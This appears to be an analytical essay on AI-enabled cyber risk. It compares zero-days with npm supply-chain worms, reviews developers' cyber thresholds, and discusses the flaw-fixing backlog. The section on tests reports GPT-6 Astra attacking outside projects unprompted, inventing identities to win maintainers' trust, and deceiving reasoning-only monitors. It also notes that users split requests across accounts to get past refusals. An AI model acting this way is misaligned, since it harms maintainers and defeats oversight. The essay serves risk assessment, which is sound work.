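In a steady state, the number of zero-days in secret use equals the number that come to light each year multiplied by the average time they were in use beforehand. At 90 a year, that gives about 90 if the average is one year and about 620 if it is 6.9 years, the typical life in RAND's 2017 study. RAND's figure is probably too long for 2026, but neither estimate includes zero-days that never come to light.

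Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls. They think the true number is higher because most of these devices cannot run the usual detection software. They also found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days, well below the share in 2021 and 2022, possibly because browsers have become harder to attack or because attackers have become better at hiding.

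Companies also lose evidence when they delete old logs. Kutscher describes intrusions with a spying program called BRICKSTORM that lasted nearly 400 days. Companies often keep their network logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone by the time they discovered the intrusion. Mandiant's percentages include only intrusions with a known starting point, so they leave out cases like these. If zero-days are more common among long, quiet intrusions, the percentages understate their share.

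Corrupted open-source packages are easier to find than corrupted commercial software, because anyone can download and inspect them. The backdoor in SolarWinds' commercial software remained undetected for months after customers began installing it. A count based on public registries will therefore include a three-hour account takeover but may miss a much more serious build-system compromise.

The breach figures also cover only attackers' choices before Mythos Preview and before most of the package attacks listed above. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December 2025.

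### From downloads to losses

Accounts of supply-chain attacks usually begin with the number of downloads. For a download to lead to a loss, somebody has to install the malicious version while it is available, and the attacker has to use it, or something it steals, to get into a system that matters. The victim then has to lose money or secrets in the break-in. The number of cases usually falls at each step.

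Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that about 99% of the cloud environments Wiz measured contained the npm packages debug and chalk, but only about 10% contained the malicious versions from the September 2025 attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Code Reached 10% of Cloud Environments*, the malware was designed to steal cryptocurrency from people using web pages. It could do that only if a company had built it into a page and someone with a suitable wallet then visited that page.

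Other package attacks steal credentials, which makes the eventual harm harder to trace. The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 and spread in the same way as the later Mini Shai-Hulud. A second wave followed on 24 November. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 corrupted packages in that wave, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads.

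Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* reports that credentials stolen in the November wave were exposed in more than 19,000 public code repositories. It adds that the attackers' mistakes limited the damage, because the worm sometimes failed to include its main malicious file. Wiz estimates that the worm stole about 400,000 raw secrets, according to Techzine, which also reports that many of the npm credentials among them still worked when researchers discovered the leak.

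The number of stolen secrets, 400,000, is a very poor measure of the loss, which depends on how many are usable and how many somebody uses. Suppose, with invented rates, that 2% still work and that 1% of those lead to a successful ransomware attack. At the $800,000 of harm per attack assumed in the earlier case, the resulting 80 attacks would do $64 million of harm. If both rates were 10%, there would be 4,000 attacks and $3.2 billion of harm.

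### ChainDrop's two billion downloads

ChainDrop had a much greater reach than Shai-Hulud. On 4 August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a package for storing data. Microsoft says the worm spread from there to packages from multiple unrelated publishers. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports 444 corrupted packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* gives a lower figure of more than 1,300 versions.

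Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports that the affected packages total two billion installs a month. Much of that total probably counts the same installations more than once. Three packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, account for about 1.7 billion of it, at 550 million to 565 million each. Antipov points out that the same projects use several of the affected packages, so download counts do not show how many computers were infected. The totals for flat-cache and file-entry-cache differ by less than 2%, as one would expect if most projects that download one also download the other.

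If the same projects account for nearly all downloads of the three packages, the 1.7 billion downloads represent fewer than 600 million separate installations a month, or about 3.3 million every four hours. Many of these would be automated systems downloading the same software again, and only installations that requested the newest version could have received the worm.

The observed harm was much smaller. Unit 42 (2026) detected the worm running in 10 environments and found 453 public repositories that matched its pattern for storing stolen data. Unit 42 can see only some of the victims. The worm also used the repositories only when it could not reach the attackers' own server, so most of the stolen data may have gone to that server, where outsiders could not count it.

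Shai-Hulud's November wave left about 42 times as many repositories as Unit 42 found for ChainDrop, although the packages it corrupted had less than a twentieth of the weekly downloads. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the November wave relied on public repositories to carry stolen data. Even so, ranking the two attacks by downloads gives the opposite order from ranking them by visible theft.

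Likhith also counted at least 14 compromised organisations, and Muncaster lists Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik among the companies with affected packages. Attackers who corrupted a company's package could publish under its name, but they may not have reached its customer records or money. There is no reliable total for the losses from ChainDrop.

Public code may also have saved the attackers most of the work of writing a worm, though they still had to get into the first maintainer's account. Microsoft identifies the worm as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud. According to Unit 42, the attackers registered their first internet addresses on 22 May, ten days after Shai-Hulud's code became public, and attacked 74 days later.

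### One attack or several

One package attack often leads to others, and analysts have to decide where one ends and the next begins. In early 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. That led to the compromise of LiteLLM, which programs use to connect to different AI models. The same attackers probably compromised software from Telnyx, a communications company, three days later.

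If an analyst treats the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises as one attack, the harm includes the harm to LiteLLM's users, and the effort includes compromising both projects. If the analyst treats them as two attacks, the second seems to have taken very little effort, because the first had already provided a way in. Either method is consistent, but it is a mistake to count LiteLLM's victims in the harm from Trivy and then count them again as victims of a separate attack that took almost no effort.

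The same problem affects worms on a larger scale. ChainDrop could count as one attack that corrupted 444 packages, or as 444 account takeovers and releases. The second method would make package attacks look extremely common and each one almost harmless. Counting ChainDrop once is better for a comparison with zero-days, because the attackers made one decision to release it and paid to prepare it once.

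### WannaCry, MOVEit and Log4Shell

The best-known exploits have better evidence of harm, but they did harm in different ways, and some were not zero-days when attackers used them.

WannaCry encrypted more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries within days, according to *Cyber Superstorms*, an essay on how AI could make large security crises more frequent. Halstead and Righetti's estimate of $1 billion in damage is about $5,000 per computer. WannaCry is good evidence of how much harm a powerful exploit can do, but not of who can afford to develop one, because North Korea used a leaked exploit for a flaw that already had a patch.

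The 2023 attack on MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files, is a clearer example of criminals using a zero-day. The Cl0p group exploited a flaw in the program before the flaw became public, stole data and demanded money to keep it private. Government agencies, hospitals and financial companies used the program, so one flaw gave the attackers access to the records of many organisations. Such theft can harm people who have never heard of the program, and their losses are much harder to add up than the cost of a stopped production line.

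In a similar campaign in 2025, an attacker claiming to belong to Cl0p used a zero-day in Oracle's business software from at least 9 August, weeks before there was a patch, and began sending extortion emails to executives in late September. Charrier and colleagues link the Cl0p name mainly to a criminal group called FIN11, which they or others have seen using zero-days in four of the last five years. FIN11 would be unlikely to keep using zero-days if it lost money on them, so it probably profits from them, though its costs and earnings are unknown.

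Much of the harm from Log4Shell came from the work of responding to it. The affected component was in an estimated 93% of companies' cloud environments. *Cyber Superstorms* cites a survey in which 52% of security teams spent several weeks to more than a month on repairs. In the same survey, 27% of organisations became less secure in other ways because they had moved staff to this work. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

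*Cyber Superstorms* estimates the direct cost of the response at $1 billion to $10 billion, with a wider range if later breaches are included. As a rough check, the department's hours cost $3.3 million at $100 an hour, so $1 billion would equal the effort of about 300 such departments and $10 billion about 3,000. Given how many large companies used the component, the low end seems quite plausible. The high end would require much more spending by smaller organisations or outside consultants.

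These costs are hard to include in a measure of harm per dollar of attack, because companies had to search for the flaw and repair it whether or not anyone attacked them. Much of the harm therefore came from the discovery of a serious flaw in widely used software, and it would have occurred even if attackers had spent nothing. Similarly, after a package attack, thousands of companies may have to replace their keys although few suffer a break-in.

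### NotPetya and the problem of shared blame

NotPetya, which combined a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software with leaked exploits, did about $10 billion of damage. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to reach others, including some already patched against those exploits.

One way to measure how much the exploits and the corrupted update each contributed to NotPetya's damage is to estimate the damage without each one. WannaCry used the same leaked exploit without a corrupted update and did about $1 billion of damage, although a researcher stopped it early. No similar case shows what the NotPetya update would have done without the exploits. Suppose, for this calculation, that it would also have done $1 billion.

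Taking away either the exploits or the update alone would then have prevented $9 billion of the harm. These two contributions add up to $18 billion, although the total damage was $10 billion, because most of the harm needed both. Giving each route its full contribution therefore counts much of the damage twice.

The Shapley value is game theorists' standard method for dividing a joint result. It averages what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes second. In this example, the update and the exploits each add $1 billion if they come first and $9 billion if they come second, so each receives $5 billion. If the update alone would have done $3 billion of damage, its share would be $6 billion and the exploits' share $4 billion. The method avoids double counting, but the split depends on how much damage each would have done alone, which nobody knows. It also gives the stolen passwords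 no share.

How NotPetya is classified matters a great deal because there are so few comparable events. Exploits account for all $11 billion of the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya if NotPetya is counted as an exploit, but only $1 billion if it is counted as a supply-chain attack. It makes more sense to treat NotPetya as a combined attack and to check whether any conclusion about the two routes still holds without it.

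NotPetya also shows that a supply-chain attack can have a small initial reach and still do enormous harm. The accounting software was mainly useful to companies doing business in Ukraine, and its reach was tiny compared with keyv's or Axios's. The attackers wanted to destroy data and had a way to spread beyond the software's own users. The people behind the package worms have mostly stolen credentials, which may do little damage at first and more later.

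### How often a flaw becomes a crisis

*Cyber Superstorms* counts crises instead. It defines a superstorm as an event centred on a vulnerability that forces organisations across one or more industries into emergency work for weeks or longer. The flaw must be in widely used software, be usable without a password or unusual skill, and give the attacker substantial control or access to a lot of data.

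The essay lists 15 such events between 2014 and 2025, or 1.25 a year. Three occurred in the first six years and 12 in the last six, so the rate rose from 0.5 to 2 a year. Five of the 12 were in 2021. The essay's conclusion gives the historical rate as roughly one every two years, which matches only the first six years.

Some of the rise may come from the way the list was made. The essay identifies superstorms partly by whether CISA issued an emergency order telling federal agencies to act within days, a practice that did not exist when the earliest events happened. The essay also suggests that the amount of software in use has grown and that tools for finding flaws have improved.

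The essay's three scenarios for the effect of AI multiply the long-term rate of 1.25 events a year. The essay gives the severe scenario as 8 to 12 events a year in one place and 3 to 5 in another. The first range matches both the stated multiplier of 6 to 10 and the essay's cost estimate for that scenario, so the second is probably an error. The table applies each multiplier to the long-term rate and to the more recent rate.

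| Scenario | Multiplier | Events a year, from 1.25 | Events a year, from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Conservative | 1.5–2 | 1.9–2.5 | 3–4 |
| Moderate | 3–5 | 3.8–6.3 | 6–10 |
| Severe | 6–10 | 7.5–12.5 | 12–20 |

The starting rate matters most for the conservative scenario. Starting from 1.25 events a year, that scenario produces about two a year, which might look like forecast growth but is no more than the average since 2020.

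The essay uses its $1 billion to $10 billion estimate for Log4Shell as the cost of every superstorm. On that basis, superstorms now cost $1.25 billion to $12.5 billion a year at the long-term rate, or $2 billion to $20 billion at the recent one. Both ranges are probably too high because Log4Shell, the best-documented case on the list, was unusually widespread, while several of the others affected a single company's firewalls or remote-access equipment. But if two crises came close together, the second could cost more than usual because the people needed to deal with it would still be busy with the first.

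The list can't be used to tell which route causes more crises, because the essay deliberately leaves out supply-chain compromises to focus on AI that finds vulnerabilities. The essay acknowledges that SolarWinds caused a response on the same scale, and adding it would bring the total to 16. The list does still include NotPetya, which arrived through a corrupted update and is counted with WannaCry as one event. The package worms are harder to classify. They forced many companies to replace keys and rebuild systems, but too little is public to tell whether that emergency work lasted for weeks.

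## Deciding which AI capabilities deserve most concern

Better AI may add little to the danger of an attack that is already cheap and common, but a lot to the danger of one that almost nobody can afford today. It therefore helps to separate present danger, the harm expected from an attack at today's costs, from added danger, the extra harm expected once AI has changed those costs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks through software packages do $3 billion of harm a year and zero-day exploits do $2 billion. Suppose also that better AI would raise the harm from package attacks by a third, to $4 billion, and triple the harm from zero-days, to $6 billion. Package attacks do more harm today, but better AI would add $4 billion of harm through zero-days and only $1 billion through package attacks.

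An AI developer deciding whether to release a model should look at how much danger the model would add, because attackers will do the rest of the harm with or without it. Present danger is the better measure for a company choosing what to repair this month.

How much danger a new model adds depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for capabilities whose harms are "net new", meaning nobody could have caused them at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also considers what other public models can do. If they are as capable and have few protections, one more release probably adds little risk. A capability that spread in 2025 could therefore count as new for OpenAI but as a small addition for Google. If every developer compared its model only with its rivals' latest models,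 each release could look harmless while the total danger kept growing.

### How much of the cost AI can remove

AI rarely makes every part of an attack cheaper. Suppose an attack costs *C*, and AI makes a share *s* of that cost *f* times cheaper while the rest stays the same:

*new cost = C × (1 − s + s/f)*

The table applies this rule to three invented attacks, with AI making its share of the work 100 times cheaper in each.

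| Attack (invented figures) | Old cost | Share AI makes cheaper | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploit | $1 million | 80% | $208,000 |
| Maintainer infiltration | $1 million | 30% | $703,000 |
| Account takeover | $20,000 | 60% | $8,120 |

For the exploit, $800,000 of the cost falls to $8,000 and the other $200,000 stays the same. The infiltration keeps about 70% of its cost because most of the work is waiting and earning trust.

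Once AI is cheap, the share of the work it can do matters more than further cuts in its cost. If AI made its part of the exploit 10,000 times cheaper instead of 100 times, the total would fall only from $208,000 to about $200,000. If its part stayed 100 times cheaper but grew from 80% of the work to 99%, the total would fall to $19,900. An AI that can do the last steps that still need a skilled person is therefore more worrying than one that does the easy steps even more cheaply.

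The attack whose cost falls by the largest percentage also does not necessarily gain the most new attackers. The exploit becomes 79% cheaper and the account takeover 59% cheaper, but individual hackers, a numerous group that RAND calls OC2, can now afford the takeover. The exploit still requires a criminal group's budget.

The 30% figure for infiltration applies only if waiting is expensive. A state agency that is content to wait, and has other work for its staff meanwhile, may count only the labour. If AI did 90% of that labour at a hundredth of the cost, the infiltration would cost the agency about 11% of what it did before.

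Phishing suggests that attacks may not increase when AI improves a step that already cost attackers little. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributes to the closure of Freenom, a company that had given away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI.

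The cost-share rule also assumes that AI doesn't change an attack's chance of success, which is doubtful for phishing. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. Even if both kinds of email cost the same to send, each click would then cost the attacker less than a quarter as much.

### Zero-days or ordinary intrusion

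Halstead and Righetti think exploit development matters most because it limits who can carry out the worst attacks. Their best evidence is the leak of the National Security Agency's exploits in April 2017. WannaCry and NotPetya both followed within about two months, so the attackers evidently had the other skills they needed. Their survey respondents also broadly agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other work such a worm requires, often by a factor of ten or more.

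The leak provides less evidence about lone hackers. Anyone could download the exploits, but both of the worms that did at least $1 billion of damage came from states. Individuals may have lacked other skills or the wish to do so much harm. Halstead and Righetti's respondents disagreed sharply about what mid-level attackers can do, so it is uncertain how many of them would become a serious threat if they had an AI-written exploit. Still, if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, Halstead and Righetti's model implies $1 billion to $10 billion of extra expected damage a year from the first major worm.

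Others think people with this concern overlook how attackers get into most organisations. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026), written for the security company TrustedSec, says that criminals mostly get in through stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment and known flaws. A ransomware group with a working password has no reason to pay for a zero-day. Elze adds that most flaws never matter to attackers, who can only use those they can reach at a worthwhile cost. CSIS similarly notes that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware.

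This argument is right about zero-days but overstates how often attackers log in with stolen credentials. Verizon found that exploited flaws now begin more breaches than stolen credentials do. Many of those flaws are n-days, and Elze expects AI to make n-days more dangerous by shortening the time between a patch and a working exploit. Elze also expects intruders already inside a network to gain further privileges more easily. Cheaper exploit writing can therefore do a lot of harm even if attackers never use it for a zero-day.

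Cheaper zero-days matter most to organisations that attackers cannot easily enter by other means, such as Google. There are few of these, but a break-in at one could affect a great many people. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that some large technology companies have millions or billions of users who depend on them. Zero-days could therefore account for much of the added danger even if most organisations are easy to enter.

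Murphy and Stone are more worried about organisations that neglect security and have so far been lucky. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication. In their view, such companies have often escaped attack because there are far more vulnerable companies than people trained to attack them. An AI that replaces skilled attackers removes that protection.

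This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI changes little because most organisations are already easy to break into. It is a weaker reason to worry about zero-days, because attackers will usually be able to breach a neglected company with an automated version of a familiar attack. But Murphy and Stone add that attackers will develop exploits sooner, so companies that only catch up with today's best practice will still be too slow.

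Elze is more hopeful about the long run, because whole types of attack have declined before. Criminals could rent browser exploit kits cheaply until browser makers removed the plug-ins the kits relied on. Stealing card data from shops' tills became less profitable after shops adopted chip cards and better encryption. But shops made those changes only after years of heavy losses, so this history gives little reason for optimism about the next few years.

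Supply-chain attacks are a reason for concern about other capabilities, namely deceiving people, maintaining false identities for a long time and working without supervision. CSIS describes North Korean workers who use AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false names. They alter photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and manage several accounts, and coding assistants help them do three or four jobs at once. Someone who can keep that many employers satisfied could probably also maintain several identities in open-source projects. People still run these schemes, so they show that AI saves labour, not that it can carry out a long deception alone. During the British exercise in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to infiltrate a real project without human help, but failed.

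Dmitry Galov, who leads a research team at the security company Kaspersky, expects AI to give attackers more capacity without replacing them. He told Techzine that the attacks will stay the same and that defenders can stop them in the same way. That may be true of each attack, but if attackers make ten times as many attempts, a defence that stops 99% of them will let through ten times as many attacks as before.

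The ability to develop elite exploits deserves the most concern as a cause of the largest disasters, because no cheaper attack can spread to as many computers without anyone installing anything. The ability to work without supervision may matter more for the total number of breaches, since it reduces the labour in every kind of attack. The case for putting deception first is weaker, because account takeovers are already cheap and AI shortens infiltrations much less than it reduces their labour. But there is very little evidence about how well AI can deceive maintainers, so this ranking could easily change.

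### The developers' thresholds

Major AI developers publish capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cyberattacks. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can either "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

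The condition about human help makes sense under the cost-share rule, because the remaining human work sets a minimum cost. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its coming model GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating.

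A supply-chain attack could also meet the Critical threshold, since a new strategy against a well-defended target might involve compromising its suppliers. But zero-day exploits are the only method named in the threshold. Successful social engineering appears elsewhere in OpenAI's framework, under "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI studies but does not track as closely.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal obligations, repeats the Critical definition in its highest cyber tier. It lists the ability to insert "hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review" as an example under loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a model. Someone infiltrating an open-source project needs this same skill. A developer worried about loss of control mainly wants to know whether a model would plant such a flaw on its own initiative, whereas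 a criminal would instruct the model to plant one.

The two documents also differ in how much harm they require. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The governance document uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, would meet the governance document's threshold but not the framework's. A series of package attacks that each did $50 million of damage would not meet the governance document's threshold, however large the total. It might meet the framework's, which does not mention single incidents, but only if the total reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

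Google's cyber category covers models that help to develop, prepare or carry out an attack, which is broad enough to include both zero-day exploits and supply-chain attacks. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear before its critical levels, but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and misalignment, not for cyberattacks. Google treats harmful manipulation as a separate category, so the deception in a supply-chain attack could be left out of both the cyber and manipulation categories.

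The four capability thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. None concerns cyber capabilities. The policy covers only the most extreme harms, and Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic clearly takes cyber risks seriously, since it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but outsiders have no cyber threshold in the policy to compare that decision with.

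### What the tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind Astra's Critical rating, most of which measure how well the model finds flaws and writes exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of patched Chrome flaws, but OpenAI thinks prior knowledge may have inflated the score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days during the test.

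OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain for the browser, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. Astra adapted the chain to the official version in another 12 hours. It also wrote an exploit for the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI published these times but not the cost of the work.

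Neither result is an elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's sense, because the browser attack needs someone to open a file and the operating-system attack needs an account on the machine. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the flaws it found would let a stranger read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all seven in the top category. The Critical rating therefore shows a large increase in capability, but not that Astra can produce the exploits a major worm would need.

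The tests closest to supply-chain attacks are in other parts of the system card.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What the model does | What the test measures | Part of the system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploits 41 known flaws | Exploit writing | Cybersecurity |
| Expert-led tests | Attacks a browser and an operating system | Finding and exploiting zero-days | Cybersecurity |
| CyScenarioBench | Carries out long attack scenarios | Sustained attacks | Cybersecurity |
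| Out of Scope Supply Chain Attack | Faces a very hard task with outside projects apparently within reach | Whether it attacks them without being asked | Alignment |
| OAI-repo Sabotage v2 | Does ordinary coding and secret sabotage, as instructed | Whether AI monitors notice | Monitorability |

In UK AISI's supply-chain test, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly prohibited it. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious contributions, invented identities and submitted useful code first to build trust. The rate depends heavily on the set-up, and was 32% in the institute's separate set of 100 simulated challenges.

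These figures measure how often Astra attempts an attack and provide little evidence of whether it would succeed. Other AI models simulated everything outside Astra, including any developers it tried to deceive. A low rate also offers little reassurance about misuse, because a model that never attacks on its own initiative might still attack for a user who disguises the request.

The sabotage test comes closer to measuring whether a model can hide malicious work. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at deceiving monitors that could see only its written reasoning, but it almost never deceived a specialised monitor that could also see everything it did. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that an open-source maintainer will probably see neither the agent's original task nor its reasoning. Astra's near-zero success against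 the specialised monitor therefore doesn't show that a maintainer would notice a hidden flaw.

None of these tests measures how often a model, when asked, could win a real maintainer's trust or get a hidden flaw past a human reviewer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own test has a similar gap. Its 100 questions cover many attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue, but none from initial access, the stage that includes phishing and supply-chain compromise, or from resource development, the stage that includes setting up false accounts.

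The gap exists partly because exploits are easy to grade. A computer can check whether an exploit has retrieved a secret from the target, whereas a test of deception needs people who have agreed to take part and do not know which contributions are malicious. OpenAI also tracks a capability closely only if it is measurable. The ability to deceive maintainers is less likely to get a threshold until someone builds a test for it, and developers have less reason to build one while there is no threshold.

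Lukošiūtė and Swanda object more generally that a high test score does not measure risk. An analyst also needs to know how often attackers would use the capability, which depends on whether it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill and avoids detection. The harm depends on who adopts it and whether it lets them do anything new. As a warning, they cite research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool image-recognition systems. Thousands of papers discuss these, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases of attackers using the sophisticated versions to do harm.

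They wrote in early 2025, when models were far weaker, and their estimate of the practical effects now looks too low. Their request for economic measures has held up better. OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time or cost of an attack in three disaster scenarios: a worm, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into the financial system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises companies to look for the bottlenecks where AI would help attackers most. Irregular estimated that Astra's computing cost per solved challenge was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. A comparable figure for supply-chain attacks would need to include the hours of human help and the number of maintainers who refused.

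### Open-weight release

Safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and remove its refusals, and no company can monitor how they use it. Halstead and Righetti assume this kind of release, with no safeguards, when they estimate the extra damage from worms.

They also asked respondents about two alternatives: keeping the model on the company's own servers with safeguards, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before releasing the weights. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough. Verizon's figures support both sides. The median full repair takes well under four months, but organisations have not fully repaired most of the flaws known to be under attack.

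Open-weight release probably helps attackers more with exploits than with deception. According to Gooding, Astra at launch would help users review and patch code but refused to write even demonstration exploits. OpenAI can often recognise a request for an exploit, but a request to fix a bug or write a polite message to a maintainer looks the same whether or not the user is planning an attack. Safeguards therefore obstruct exploit development more than infiltration, and attackers can remove those safeguards once the weights are open.

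Safeguards protect only partially, even against exploits. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The company has further checks outside the model, but it acknowledges that users can split a harmful project into acceptable-looking pieces across several accounts. Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected safeguards mainly to stop less skilled attackers. Those attackers would also gain the most from a ready-made exploit.

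Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits. Their median expert expected AI to reach that point in 2031 and their median forecaster in 2029, but both answered before Mythos Preview existed, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late. The first open release of such a model could also weaken the safeguards on others, because a company could use Google's reasoning about added risk to argue that its own equally capable model made little difference.

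## Deciding where defenders should spend

Money spent on fixing flaws does little to stop supply-chain attacks, because these attacks use the permission a company gives its suppliers to run code on its machines, and patching does not remove that permission. The attackers who took over Axios did not need a flaw in its code, and a company that had installed every security update could still have received the malicious version.

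### Finding flaws and fixing them

Searching for flaws helps defenders if it leaves fewer for attackers to find. Murphy and Stone summarise earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who reasoned that an unchanging program has a finite number of flaws. If both sides search only a little, a flaw the attacker finds is probably one the defender has missed, but if both search hard, the defender can find nearly all of them. Real programs keep changing, so new flaws replace some of the old ones.

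Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker secretly knows five. If the program's maker fixes 20 at random, the attacker loses one on average. If the maker fixes 90, the attacker loses four or five. In practice, the flaws the maker fixes probably overlap with the attacker's more than chance would predict, because people using similar AI models tend to find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that such rediscovery is becoming more common. A flaw the maker finds is therefore more likely to be one that attackers also find, which makes fixing it more valuable and leaving it unfixed more dangerous.

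Flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses the 2 November version. The table uses the breakdown in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

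| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| **Total in the ledger** | **7,349** |

Another 30,617 findings are not in the ledger. By this count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them. VulnCheck adds that Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings between early September and early November but only 15 more fixes.

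The true number of fixes is higher than VulnCheck's count. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI website KIberblick, compares that count with Anthropic's own dashboard, which shows released fixes for 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. Only 217 of the 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the company's harsh tone. Still, 12% is low and close to the figure from May, when maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws (14%), according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Maintainers are fixing more flaws than before, but the backlog has grown just as fast.

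Part of the delay comes before maintainers see a report. *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them, leaving maintainers to check them. The curl project rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Curl is unusually well audited, so other projects may find the reports more useful.

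Organisations with paid staff do much better at fixing bugs. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 alone, almost twice the number marked fixed in Anthropic's whole ledger. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. The ledger leaves out fixes like these, which companies make in their own products. For volunteer projects, paying people to check reports and release fixes would probably now prevent more harm than paying to search for more bugs.

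Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws, and 45 days for the rest. It reasons that other people's models will increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping them secret for long protects nobody. This is sound for flaws that attackers would soon have found anyway, but for others, users will be exposed to a published flaw if an overworked volunteer misses the deadline. Anthropic plans to send a patch with its reports where it can, and to make exceptions for software that is hard to update.

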